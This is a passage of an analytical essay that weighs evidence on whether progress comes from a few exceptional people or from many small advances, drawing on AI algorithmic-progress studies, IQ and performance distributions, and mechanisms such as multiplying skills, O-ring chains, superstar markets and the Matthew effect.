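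Hanson uses this against the idea that one small team could make a breakthrough in AI and overtake the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage in which he lists fifteen objections to that idea, including that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that high-level design had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI. A reader who checked Hanson's references complained that they were much weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. One of the stronger references is Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas of computing. According to the summary in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the improvements she reviewed tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

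Hanson also proposed testing whether machine learning advanced in unusually large jumps by checking whether its citations are unusually concentrated in a few papers. He pointed to published work showing that citations have nearly the same distribution in most disciplines once one divides by the field's average, and he predicted that recent machine learning would be no exception. He also told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of the total, though that depends on what one calls small. Filippo Radicchi and colleagues, who demonstrated the common curve in 2008, fitted a lognormal with σ of about 1.14. No single paper dominates, but by the formula given earlier, the top 1% of papers receive 12% of citations and the top tenth 44%, while the bottom half receive 13%.

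A more serious problem is that the common curve may reflect how academics cite more than how fields advance. Hanson acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank in its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case every field would show the same curve however large its jumps were. He thought this unlikely, but the curve is so similar across such different subjects that citation habits seem at least as plausible an explanation as a universal law of innovation. His readers added that companies and armies may keep their largest advances secret, and that small steps can produce a sudden result. For example, many separate improvements went into the first nuclear weapon, and none produced an explosion until they were combined.

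In the same interview, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks wrong, but progress made in small steps can still be fast.

### Many changes or few in AI research

AI research allows a more direct test than citations do, because engineers can measure the effect of each change. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time on eight graphics processors. By the spring of 2025, 21 successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3, and people who expect gradual progress have cited this as 21 innovations making training 15 times faster. The count of innovations is approximate, because *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first record as the starting point and the fifth as a combination of four changes.

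Because speedups multiply, it makes sense to credit each one in proportion to its logarithm. By that measure, the largest of the first nine improvements accounted for 22% of their combined gain. Muon, a new method of adjusting the model during training and the most original of the nine, accounted for 13%.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, followed the contest until March 2026. By then, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut training time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. One of METR's researchers, with an AI model's help, sorted the records by how deep the idea was. Shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting, and moderate ones, which needed some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of 1.5, little more than a tenth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

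Much of the contestants' progress came from work done outside the contest, though. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest 1.6. A simple change in the speedrun can therefore depend on difficult work by others, as when one record gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library.

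AI agents have begun to contribute in the same piecemeal way. *Aster* (2026) lists gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% by three AI systems. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 runs in a related contest and cut the number of training steps from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930.

Over a longer period, a few changes look far more important. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two, and all the changes they tested gave a combined factor of only 7.9. These included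 the switch from the older LSTM design, which reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which handles a whole passage at once. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one. If the trend held up to the computing budgets of 2023, the factor would be 352. Chinchilla scaling, which divides computation better between model size and the amount of training text, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they accounted for contributes a factor of about 2.6.

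| Source | What it covers | Gain from each part |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Speedrun, 2024–2026 | Shallow and moderate changes 21×, deeper ones 1.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, extrapolated | Transformer 352×, Chinchilla scaling 3.7×, the rest 2.6× |

On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the two changes together for 88%. The speedrun is consistent with this because it started from a Transformer in 2024, so its records don't include the gain from inventing one. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, found no speedrun record whose benefit clearly grew with scale. Progress within a design seems to come from many small changes, but changing the design can add more than all of them combined.

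The figure of 352 is much less certain than the speedrun times. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks much of the progress came from better training data. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data gave a factor of 12.0 and newer designs a factor of 3.7. Collecting and filtering text is closer to Ortega's picture of science than inventing the Transformer is. However, the models in this test were also small, and careful filtering may matter less for large ones.

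A large advance doesn't have to come from one outstanding person. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer had eight authors, who built on skip connections from image recognition and on the attention mechanism, which others had developed for machine translation three years earlier. The people who supplied the computers also deserve part of the credit, because the gain from the Transformer grew with computing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was a factor of 77 at the budgets of 2017 and 352 by 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that, in the future too, even a leap in algorithms may bring limited gains until there is enough computing power to exploit it.

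### Research and the rest of the economy

Even if a few ideas account for most technical progress, much economic growth may come from other sources. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues this against AI company leaders who expect the main benefits of AI to come from faster science. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to private research, and Epoch AI doubles the figure to include public research, which brings the total to about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

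The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Epoch AI therefore expects AI to create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research, and thinks this will remain true even after AI can do both. It also expects widespread automation of ordinary work to come before automation of research, because research takes more than reasoning. It judged that reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. AI research needs much less laboratory work, so it may not follow that order.

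The estimate of a fifth probably understates what research contributes, because it counts investment in equipment separately, and firms buy new machines largely because somebody has invented better ones. Without new technology, each additional machine would add less to output, and growth from investment would eventually fade. In the standard theory of growth, long-run gains in output per hour come from improvements in productivity that more equipment cannot explain. These improvements were about 0.8% a year, and by Epoch AI's own figures research accounts for half of them. The other half came from people who found better ways to run a shop, a factory or a hospital, few of whom would appear in any count of papers or inventions.

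## Whether ability and performance follow a bell curve

Galton, Ogburn and Thomas disagreed about who drives progress, but all three assumed that natural ability follows a bell curve. IQ scores follow one closely, but they aren't evidence for this assumption, because test designers choose a scale that makes the scores fit the curve whatever the shape of the underlying ability.

### How IQ scores get their shape

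The designer of an IQ test gives it to a large sample of people in each age group and ranks them by raw score, the number of questions they answered correctly. The designer then converts each raw score to the number at the same percentile of a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 84% of her age group gets 115, and someone who outscores 97.7% gets 130, regardless of how many more questions the second person answered correctly. Even if the raw scores had two humps or a long tail, the converted scores would follow a bell curve.

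An IQ of 150 therefore describes a rank, with about one person in 2,300 scoring higher. It does not mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. Some British tests have used an SD of 24, on which the same rank gives a score of 180. The original IQ was a real ratio of mental age to actual age, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical fifteen-year-old scored 150. But a year of mental age is not a fixed amount of ability, and the ratio makes no sense for adults, since a typical forty-year-old does not perform twice as well as a typical twenty-year-old.

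In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, Michell (2008) calls it a prejudice to assume that mental abilities are quantities. They might allow only ranking, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which. In that case, ability has no distribution to discover.

Some statistical models of testing try to measure more than rank. In the Rasch model, the odds that a person answers a question correctly are

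odds = e^(θ − b),

where θ is the person's ability and b the question's difficulty. An advantage of one unit in θ multiplies the odds by 2.7 on every question, so the units have a constant meaning. Analysts can also estimate θ without assuming any particular shape for the group, which *Choosing Sample Distributions*, a note on Rasch methods, recommends wherever possible. But one could just as well define ability as A = e^θ and difficulty as B = e^b, and write the odds as A/B. Both versions predict exactly the same answers. If θ follows a bell curve, A follows a lognormal, and nothing in the test results favours one over the other.

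Raw scores can show whether a bell curve appears without any conversion. In *The Unicorn, The Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures*, Micceri (1989) examined 440 large samples of scores on achievement and psychological tests and found that every one departed significantly from a normal distribution. A statistical test will detect even a trivial departure in a large sample, so the variety of shapes is more informative. Some tails were as light as those of a uniform distribution, in which nobody lies more than 1.7 SD from the mean. Others were as heavy as those of a double exponential, which puts about one person in 140 more than 3 SD above the mean, five times as many as a bell curve.

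Much of this variety comes from the questions. An easy test bunches most people near full marks, and a hard one bunches most near zero with a few far above, so the same people could produce both shapes. Micceri's samples are therefore a good reason not to expect bell curves from tests, but we can't infer the shape of ability from them.

### Wechsler's ratios

One way to avoid this problem is to use measurements with a true zero and equal units, such as seconds, metres or digits remembered. David Wechsler, who put IQ on its modern scale in 1939, tried this in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to William Stephenson's 1936 review, Wechsler gathered about ninety studies of groups ranging from about 200 people to nearly 100,000. For each trait, he ranked people out of a thousand and divided the 999th value by the 2nd, which leaves out the most extreme case at each end.

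| Trait | Ratio of 999th to 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a substitution code | 3.81 |

Most of the ratios were between about 1.2 and a little over 3, and they tended to be higher for more complex tasks. Wechsler also gave a ratio of 2.30 for IQ, but it has no clear meaning, for the reasons above.

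Digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat after one presentation, fits the pattern. *Some Memory Span Test Problems* gives spans of 5 to 12 digits for one class in 1924, with an average of about 9. When the students repeated the digits backwards, the range was 4 to 10. Reaction time varies little for a more obvious reason. A typical adult takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and much of that is the time a signal needs to get from the eye through the brain to the finger. Athletics officials treat any start within a tenth of a second of the gun as a false start. So hardly anybody can be much more than twice as fast as a typical person.

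With ratios this small, the choice between a bell curve and a lognormal hardly matters. Under a bell curve, a ratio of 2.5 implies an SD of about 15% of the mean. The 999th person then does 43% better than average, and the top 1% account for 1.4% of the total. Under a lognormal, the same ratio implies a σ of about 0.16. The 999th person then does 58% better than the median, and the top 1% account for 1.5% of the total.

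Stephenson accepted the ratios for physical traits but doubted them for mental ones. Each year about 400 students took an intelligence test on entering University College London. Their scores ran from about 50 to 400, so the highest was about eight times the lowest, even in this select group. The test allowed little time per question, and weak students rarely finished a question. He thought including a wider range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds, and wrote that everything depends on what one takes to be "units of amount".

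He was right about the units. A related problem is that Wechsler's method works only for tasks that nearly everyone can do to some extent. If a thousand random adults took an exam in quantum mechanics, the second-worst would score zero, and the ratio of the second-best score to the second-worst would be infinite. The tasks that matter most for scientific progress are more like that exam than like card sorting. His method also ignores anyone rarer than one in a thousand, which in a country of 60 million leaves out the top 60,000 people.

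The ratios also don't show what people could do with training. Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* points out that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean what a person can do now. The essay compares this to counting the suitcases in a car's boot instead of measuring how many it could hold. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that an ordinary student had raised his digit span from 7 to 79 in about 230 hours of practice, largely by recoding the digits as running times.

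By Stephenson's account, Wechsler believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in output. People on both sides of the argument about progress can therefore use his data.

### Genes that add and genes that multiply

Tests do not settle how ability is distributed, so some people argue from its causes. Studies of hundreds of thousands of people have linked more than a thousand places in the genome to test scores or years of schooling, nearly all with tiny effects. If many small, independent effects add up, the central limit theorem predicts a bell curve. Very low scores are more common than this curve predicts, because a single mutation, an extra chromosome or a brain injury can have a large effect.

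In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu drew a striking conclusion from the additive picture. A simplified version of it supposes that 10,000 genetic variants affect ability. Everyone carries two copies of each, every copy has an even chance of being the favourable version, and each favourable copy adds the same amount. The average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, with an SD of

√(20,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 71 copies.

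The luckiest of the world's eight billion people would have about 450 more favourable copies than average, or 6.3 of these SDs. That is 52% of the total instead of 50%. If genes account for half the variation in ability, one SD of ability corresponds to 100 copies, so a person with all 20,000 favourable copies would be 100 SD above the average. Hsu reached roughly the same figure and translated it into an IQ of more than 1,000. On this view, human genetic variation allows far more ability than even the most gifted people alive have.

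Plant breeding shows that combining existing variants can take a population far outside its original range. In an experiment that began in Illinois in 1896, breeders raised the oil content of maize from about 5% to about 20% over a century of selection. The extrapolation to people is much less secure, because it assumes that effects keep adding up in combinations that nobody has ever had. Two variants that each help an average brain may be redundant together, and some may raise test scores but harm health. Physical limits, such as the brain's energy supply, may also stop the gains long before 100 SD.

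An IQ of 1,000 is also undefined, since IQ expresses rank and no population is large enough to contain that rank. Estimating how much better such a person would perform requires an absolute scale and a rule for combining effects. Suppose one SD is worth 15% of average performance, as for a task with a Wechsler ratio of 2.5. If effects add, a person 100 SD above the average performs 16 times as well as the average. If effects multiply, with the same spread among living people, that person performs more than three million times as well (e^15). Yet at 3 SD, about as far as most studies reach, the two rules give 1.45 and 1.57 times the average, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

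The factors behind ability may multiply, because biological growth compounds and mental skills depend on one another. A good memory, for example, is of little use to someone who cannot concentrate. Defenders of the additive view reply that genetic studies of IQ find mostly additive effects, but scaling IQ to a bell curve could itself have produced that result. If ability were a product of many factors and followed a lognormal distribution, converting it to a bell curve would amount to taking its logarithm, which turns multiplied factors into added ones. Evidence that genetic effects add on the IQ scale is therefore compatible with their multiplying on an absolute scale.

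### Output in ordinary jobs

Job performance can be measured in more natural units, such as parts assembled or customers served. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, combined studies of individual workers' output. They corrected the figures for measurement error and for employers having already turned away weaker applicants. The SD of output was about 19% of the mean in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs, and considerably larger in sales. In a medium-complexity job, a worker one SD above average therefore produces 132 units for every 100 the average worker produces.

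The correction for hiring matters for estimating how much people in general differ, rather than how much colleagues do. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) noted that output would vary even more if employers took on every applicant or chose among them at random.

Daniel and Todd, relying on the 1990 study, report that output in simpler jobs follows a bell curve and that the top 1% of workers produce 3 to 3.7% of it. These shares are too high. The bell-curve formula given earlier puts the top 1%'s share at 1.5% for an SD of 19%, and at 1.9% for an SD of 32%. To reach 3.7%, the SD would have to be as large as the mean, and about one worker in six would then have negative output. 80,000 Hours' summary says the top tenth in regular jobs produce about a quarter of output, which is also too high, since the formula gives 13 to 16%. Daniel and Todd did warn readers to check any number they meant to rely on.

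The correction affects their argument that light and heavy tails can look much alike in practice. They based it on the observation that the most productive 1% of scientists with long careers write 4.0% of the papers, hardly more than the 3.7% of output they gave for the top 1% in jobs such as cooking. With the corrected figure, the top scientists' share is about twice the top cooks'. For complex jobs, Hunter and colleagues found that output did not appear to follow a bell curve. If it followed a lognormal distribution with an SD of 48% of the mean, the top 1% would produce 3.1% of the output.

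### The dispute over star performers

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued against the bell curve far more broadly. They complained that management researchers had imposed it on their data, much as test designers impose it on IQ. Some appraisal systems forced supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve. If a supervisor put only a few people in the top grade, researchers treated this as a bias towards severity and corrected for it. If an employee had extraordinary sales, the standard advice was to drop that person from the data or adjust the figure to something more "reasonable". O'Boyle and Aguinis therefore left out all samples that relied only on supervisors' ratings.

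They collected 198 samples of 633,263 people, including researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Their measures ranged from award nominations and votes to career home runs. The largest of their five studies covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. For each field, they took the five journals with the highest impact factors and counted each author's articles there between January 2000 and June 2009. They then fitted a bell curve and a power law to the counts and compared them using a chi-square statistic, where a larger value means a worse fit. The power law fit better in all 54 fields, with an average chi-square of 23,888, compared with 44 trillion for the bell curve.

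The second number is so large because, for each level of output, the statistic squares the gap between the actual and predicted numbers of authors and divides by the predicted number. A bell curve predicts practically no authors with very many articles, so a single such author means dividing by almost zero. The result rules out a bell curve for these counts, but it does not establish a power law. The power law was compared only with the bell curve, and its own misfit of 23,888 is very large for fields averaging about 9,100 authors each.

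The design also made a bell curve nearly impossible. The data included only people with at least one article in a leading journal, and they averaged 1.9 articles each, so most must have been at the bottom of the range, with one or two.

James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett generalized this objection in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014), arguing that the choice of measure had created much of the skew. Counts of rare successes cluster near zero, samples of people who have succeeded leave out the lower part of the curve, and unequal opportunities stretch the upper part. When they looked at people doing the same job under comparable conditions, performance came much closer to a bell curve.

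Publication counts can be strongly lopsided even when researchers do not differ in ability. Suppose all researchers in a field are equally able and each publishes, on average, half an article in a leading journal per decade. By chance, 61% would publish none in a given decade and so be missing from the data. Of the rest, 77% would have one article, 19% would have two and 4% would have three or more. But chance alone cannot explain authors with dozens of such articles, so the objection weakens the evidence for large differences between researchers without removing it.

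A measure can also hide inequality. Daniel and Todd mention the film site IMDb, where users rate films from 1 to 10. On that scale, no film can get a large share of all the points, even if it is far better than the rest or earns far more. Supervisors' ratings have the same limitation, so a bell curve in ratings is no better evidence about ability than a skewed count of articles.

Aguinis later moved away from the power law. In the 2017 paper *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven distributions across 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. Besides researchers and athletes, the samples included bank tellers, call centre staff, grocery checkers and people who wired electrical equipment. The method compares how well the distributions fit each sample, discards those that fit worse and applies further rules if several remain. In 75% of the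 samples, the selected distribution had an exponential tail. This group contains the plain exponential distribution and a power law with an exponential cutoff at high values.

Exponential tails are lopsided but far less extreme than power laws, and by the technical definition given earlier they count as light. Under a plain exponential that starts at zero, the top fraction p of people produce a share of

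p × (1 − ln p),

which comes to 5.6% for the top 1% and 33% for the top tenth. That is more than a bell curve would allow, and much less than the 80/20 power law gives. The cut-off power law can be more unequal, depending on where the cut-off begins.

Joo and colleagues also linked each shape to a cause. A power law would mean that a few people receive sudden, enormous jumps in output, and a lognormal would mean that past output makes future output grow faster. They attributed exponential tails to "incremental differentiation", in which some people add to their totals in larger steps than others. But the shape does not prove the cause, because career totals would also be close to exponential if every worker produced at the same rate and had the same chance of leaving each month. Daniel and Todd give this group of papers little weight, partly because they doubt the statistics. Giving them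 little weight seems right for the exact shapes, but Clauset and colleagues also found, in other data, that power laws seldom fit best.

### Fighter aces, grants and medals

The most recent evidence comes from people at the top of competitive fields. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) tallies the victories of 1,148 German fighter aces of the Second World War, the grants of 1,323 computer scientists and 524 biologists at American universities, and the Olympic medal scores of 446 American swimmers and 137 French fencers. The highest-scoring ace had 353 victories, 1% of the group's total. The most successful swimmer had 3% of the swimmers' points.

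For each group, they kept only the people with the highest totals, trying shares from the top 20% to the top 80%, and fitted a lognormal, a power law and a geometric distribution (the whole-number version of an exponential). They then used the largest share for which the lognormal passed a test of fit. Among the curves that passed at that share, they chose the one with the best score on a standard measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

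The lognormal fitted best in all five groups, and the power law failed in all of them. Choosing the cut-off by where the lognormal fits gives it an advantage, but this probably mattered only for the swimmers, where it passed for about half the group. In the other four groups it passed at the widest cut-off tried. Its margin over the geometric curve was often small, and the geometric curve also passed for the computer scientists and the fencers and narrowly failed for the swimmers. The geometric curve is very close to the exponential, which Joo and colleagues favoured, so the two studies disagree less than their main conclusions suggest.

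Zhukov and colleagues interpret a lognormal curve as a sign of "Relative-Fairness", or tough competition in which people have repeated chances to build skill. They expected a geometric curve where success is easy and a power law where a few people dominate. When they divided the groups into periods, the lognormal fit best in nine of the 13 periods with enough data. The geometric curve fit best for biologists who received their first grants in 1996–2000, around the time the National Institutes of Health's budget doubled. The power law fit best for pilots who entered combat in 1940, when experienced Germans met less prepared opponents, and for the most recent periods of swimming and fencing.

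These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results were known, and some of the differences are tiny. Among recent swimmers, the power law and the lognormal both barely passed the test of fit. Only 42 recent fencers remained after the cut-off. Pavlidis described his hypothesis as a universal pattern across human endeavours in the University of Houston (2026) announcement of the study, but four exceptions in 13 periods are rather many for a universal pattern.

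Even a perfect lognormal fit would not show that the components of skill multiply. The data don't record how many missions a pilot flew or how many proposals a scientist submitted. German pilots generally stayed in combat until they died, were captured or could no longer fly, so scoring many victories required survival as well as skill. Two equally good pilots could end with totals of 10 and 100 if one was shot down in his first month.

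### What share the top 1% produce

We can compare these groups by the share of the top 1% without first agreeing on one curve for all of them. The figures below for jobs and for the three competitive fields come from applying the earlier formulas to the published means and SDs. Those for the competitive fields assume that a lognormal describes the whole group.

| Group and measure | Top 1% share | Source of the data |
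|---|---|---|
| Jobs of low complexity, output | 1.5% | Hunter and colleagues |
| Jobs of medium complexity, output | 1.9% | Hunter and colleagues |
| Complex jobs, output, if lognormal | 3.1% | Hunter and colleagues |
| Scientists with long careers, papers | 4.0% | Daniel and Todd |
| Scientists with long careers, citations | 7% | Daniel and Todd |
| Grant winners, aces and Olympic medallists | 5 to 8% | Zhukov and colleagues |
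| World income in 2005 | 21% | Daniel and Todd |
| Y Combinator companies, market value | over 80% | Daniel and Todd |

When the measure is close to a person's weekly work, the top 1% produce at most two or three times their proportional share. Their share is larger when the measure covers a whole career, and larger still when the measure depends on how other people respond, as citations do. This is roughly what we would expect if ability varied moderately and something else increased the differences. But the rows also involve different tasks, and research may demand rarer abilities than cooking.

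The groups also differ in how selective they are. Hiring usually narrows the differences between people in a job because it removes the weakest applicants. Yet Daniel and Todd found that output and wealth tend to be more unequal within elite groups than in the wider population, for example among scientists who publish in *Nature* compared with those who publish in less prestigious journals. They suggest that members of an elite have had more time for one success to lead to another. The figure for Y Combinator is the least useful guide to personal ability because it measures the value of companies, which depends on employees, investors and good timing as well as the founders.

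## How modest differences in ability become large differences in output

Citations and founders' fortunes are far more concentrated than output in ordinary jobs. Several mechanisms could explain the difference. Some lead a slightly abler person to produce much more. Others affect what happens to the work after it is done, and could create stars even among people of equal ability.

### Skills that multiply

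William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the transistor, published a study in 1957 of how many papers and patents the staff of research laboratories produced. One of his samples was 88 researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose output, according to Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, followed a lognormal distribution. Shockley suggested that publishing requires a chain of abilities. A researcher has to find a good problem, make progress on it, notice when a result is worth having, know when to stop and write it up, write competently, learn from criticism, send the paper off, and persist with the changes that the journal wants. If these abilities multiply, then

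papers per year = constant × F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈,

where each F is the person's level on one of the eight. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all of them publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26 times as much. If the eight contributions added up instead, the same person would publish 50% more.

A single weakness can affect output just as much. A researcher who is average at seven of the eight abilities but has a tenth of the average level on the other publishes a tenth as much as the average colleague. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a blog post by an ecologist, points out that two of the abilities amount to coping with rejection, which few academics would think of as a talent. A reader replied that collaboration changes the calculation, because a poor writer with good ideas can work with a good writer.

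The figure of 26 is correct, but it doesn't show how many such people exist. Suppose each ability varies about as much as card sorting did in Wechsler's data, with σ = 0.16. About one person in 180 would then be at least 50% above the median on any one ability. If the abilities are independent, only one person in a billion billion would be that good at all eight, so Shockley's example would never occur. The product of the eight abilities would have σ = 0.16 × √8 = 0.45, and the top 1% of researchers would write about 3% of the papers. That is a larger share than the top 1% produce in routine jobs.

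Abilities that go together produce a much wider spread. If the correlation between the logarithms of any two of them is r, then

σ = 0.16 × √(8 + 56r).

With a correlation of 0.3, the top 1% write 6% of the papers, and with perfect correlation they write 15%. The psychologist Angela Duckworth argues in *Achievement Isn't "Normal"* that exceptional achievement is rare because few people are very talented, hard-working and determined all at once. That is right if these traits are independent, but the more correlated they are, the more such people there are and the larger their share of the total output.

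Shockley also noticed that salaries vary much less than output. The best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100% more than the average one but publish ten times as much, so he thought a manager should hire the most productive people even at twice the usual pay. This reasoning assumes that all papers are equally valuable and that the best researcher would be as productive without the colleagues who keep the laboratory running.

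### Chains that fail at one step

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a stricter form of multiplication. He named it after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although thousands of other parts had worked. If a task has n steps, each with a probability q of success, and a single mistake ruins the result, the probability of completing the task is qⁿ. Over 50 steps, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 61% of attempts, while someone who gets each right 95% of the time succeeds in 8%, so the first person finishes nearly eight times as much work.

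The result depends on mistakes being fatal. If both people can check each step and repeat it once when it fails, most of the difference disappears.

| Success rate per step | 50 steps, no second attempts | 50 steps, one second attempt at each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 8% | 88% |

O-ring effects should therefore be strongest where people discover mistakes late or can't undo them, as in a rocket launch or a long clinical trial. They should be weaker in programming, where a test often reveals an error within seconds, and in mathematics when a colleague can check each lemma.

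Kremer was mainly interested in chains where different people perform the steps. Suppose 50 workers do one step each. Replacing a 95% worker with a 99% worker raises the chance of success from 58% to 61% if the other 49 are 99% workers, but only from 7.7% to 8.0% if they are 95% workers. A firm with excellent staff can therefore afford to pay more for another excellent worker, so the best people end up working together. Kremer used this to help explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries. This pattern also complicates the case for outstanding individuals, because the eightfold advantage belongs to the whole team, and any one member would add very little to a mediocre team.

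### Markets that reward the best

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can produce enormous differences in income. His explanation depends on two conditions. First, quantity must be a poor substitute for quality, as when several mediocre concerts don't add up to one superb one. Second, a producer must be able to serve many more customers at little extra cost.

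Suppose 100,000 people want to hear a singer, and 100 singers each have a hall with 1,000 seats. The best singer can sell only 1,000 tickets, so she earns more than the others only by charging more, and the other 99 fill their halls with the remaining listeners. If singers can sell recordings, the best one can serve all 100,000 listeners. At equal prices she takes the whole market, even if she is only 1% better. Patients will also pay a great deal for a surgeon who gives them a slightly better chance of survival, but she can't operate on all of them.

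The example assumes that everyone agrees on who is best. If only six listeners in ten prefer the better of two singers, she outsells her rival by 1.5 to 1. Superstar markets therefore need some agreement about quality, or something that makes people choose as though they agreed.

Films meet both conditions. In 1993, *Jurassic Park* took more than $868 million in cinemas, nearly 40 times as much as the film in hundredth place. Sornette and Zajdenweber used film earnings as a stand-in for the economic returns to research, which hardly anyone records, and found that the earnings followed a power law with α of about 1.5. If research returns follow the same law, the formula given earlier implies that the top 1% of projects would bring in 22% of the returns. The comparison is speculative, but research resembles film in meeting Rosen's two conditions, because any number of engineers can use the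 same theorem and ten weak theorems can rarely replace a strong one.

Small differences in quality do not seem to be all that matters, however. Studios and record companies employ people who can judge quality well, and those people regularly fail to pick the hits.

### Success that breeds more success

In 1968 Robert Merton described what he called the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which more is given to those who already have. A well-known scientist gets more credit than an unknown one for work of the same quality. This recognition doesn't itself increase the scientist's output, but it brings money, students and equipment, which may make the next piece of work better.

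This process can create extreme inequality among equals. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, assume that all scientists are equally able and that each citation makes a further one more likely. In one version of their model, an uncited paper has a one-in-two chance of never receiving a citation, a paper with one citation has a one-in-three chance of receiving no more, a paper with two has a one-in-four chance, and so on. Multiplying the chances of continuing gives

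½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … = 1/(m + 1)

as the share of papers with at least m citations. One paper in ten gets nine or more, and one in a thousand gets 999 or more, though no author is better than any other. Klebanov and Kuvaeva conclude that citation counts are meaningless as a measure of scientific value. That goes too far, because the model shows only that equal ability could produce such a distribution. Unequal ability could produce the same one.

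Experiments can separate the two explanations by repeating the same process from the same starting point. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online music market in which 14,341 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some participants could not see what others had chosen, and the experimenters used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The experimenters split the rest among eight separate "worlds", where download counts started at zero and each participant saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

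Showing the counts made the successful songs more successful and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects grew when the experimenters made the counts more prominent. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. One song that ranked 26th of 48 on quality came first in one world and 40th in another.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the best songs recovered in the long run. Quality seems to limit how much a song's success can vary, and the limits are loosest for songs of middling quality. How far this applies to science is uncertain. A listener loses nothing by downloading a bad song because others did, whereas a chemist who builds on a bad result will probably find out, though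 perhaps only after a year of work.

### Near misses for a grant

Testing for the Matthew effect among scientists requires finding people who were equally promising before one of them succeeded. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) found such people in a Dutch programme that gives grants of up to €250,000 to researchers with recent doctorates. Committees scored the applicants, and everyone above a fixed line got a grant. Applicants just above and just below the line had almost the same scores, so which of them won was nearly a matter of chance.

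Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The winners were also more likely to win a mid-career grant (26% against 10%) and to become full professors (28% against 19%). There was no such gap between other neighbouring ranks, which suggests that the first grant itself caused the gap.

Some of the gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Among those who applied, 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. On these figures, the difference in applications accounts for between a third and a half of the gap in mid-career grants, depending on which group's success rate one uses, and the winners' better treatment or better proposals account for the rest.

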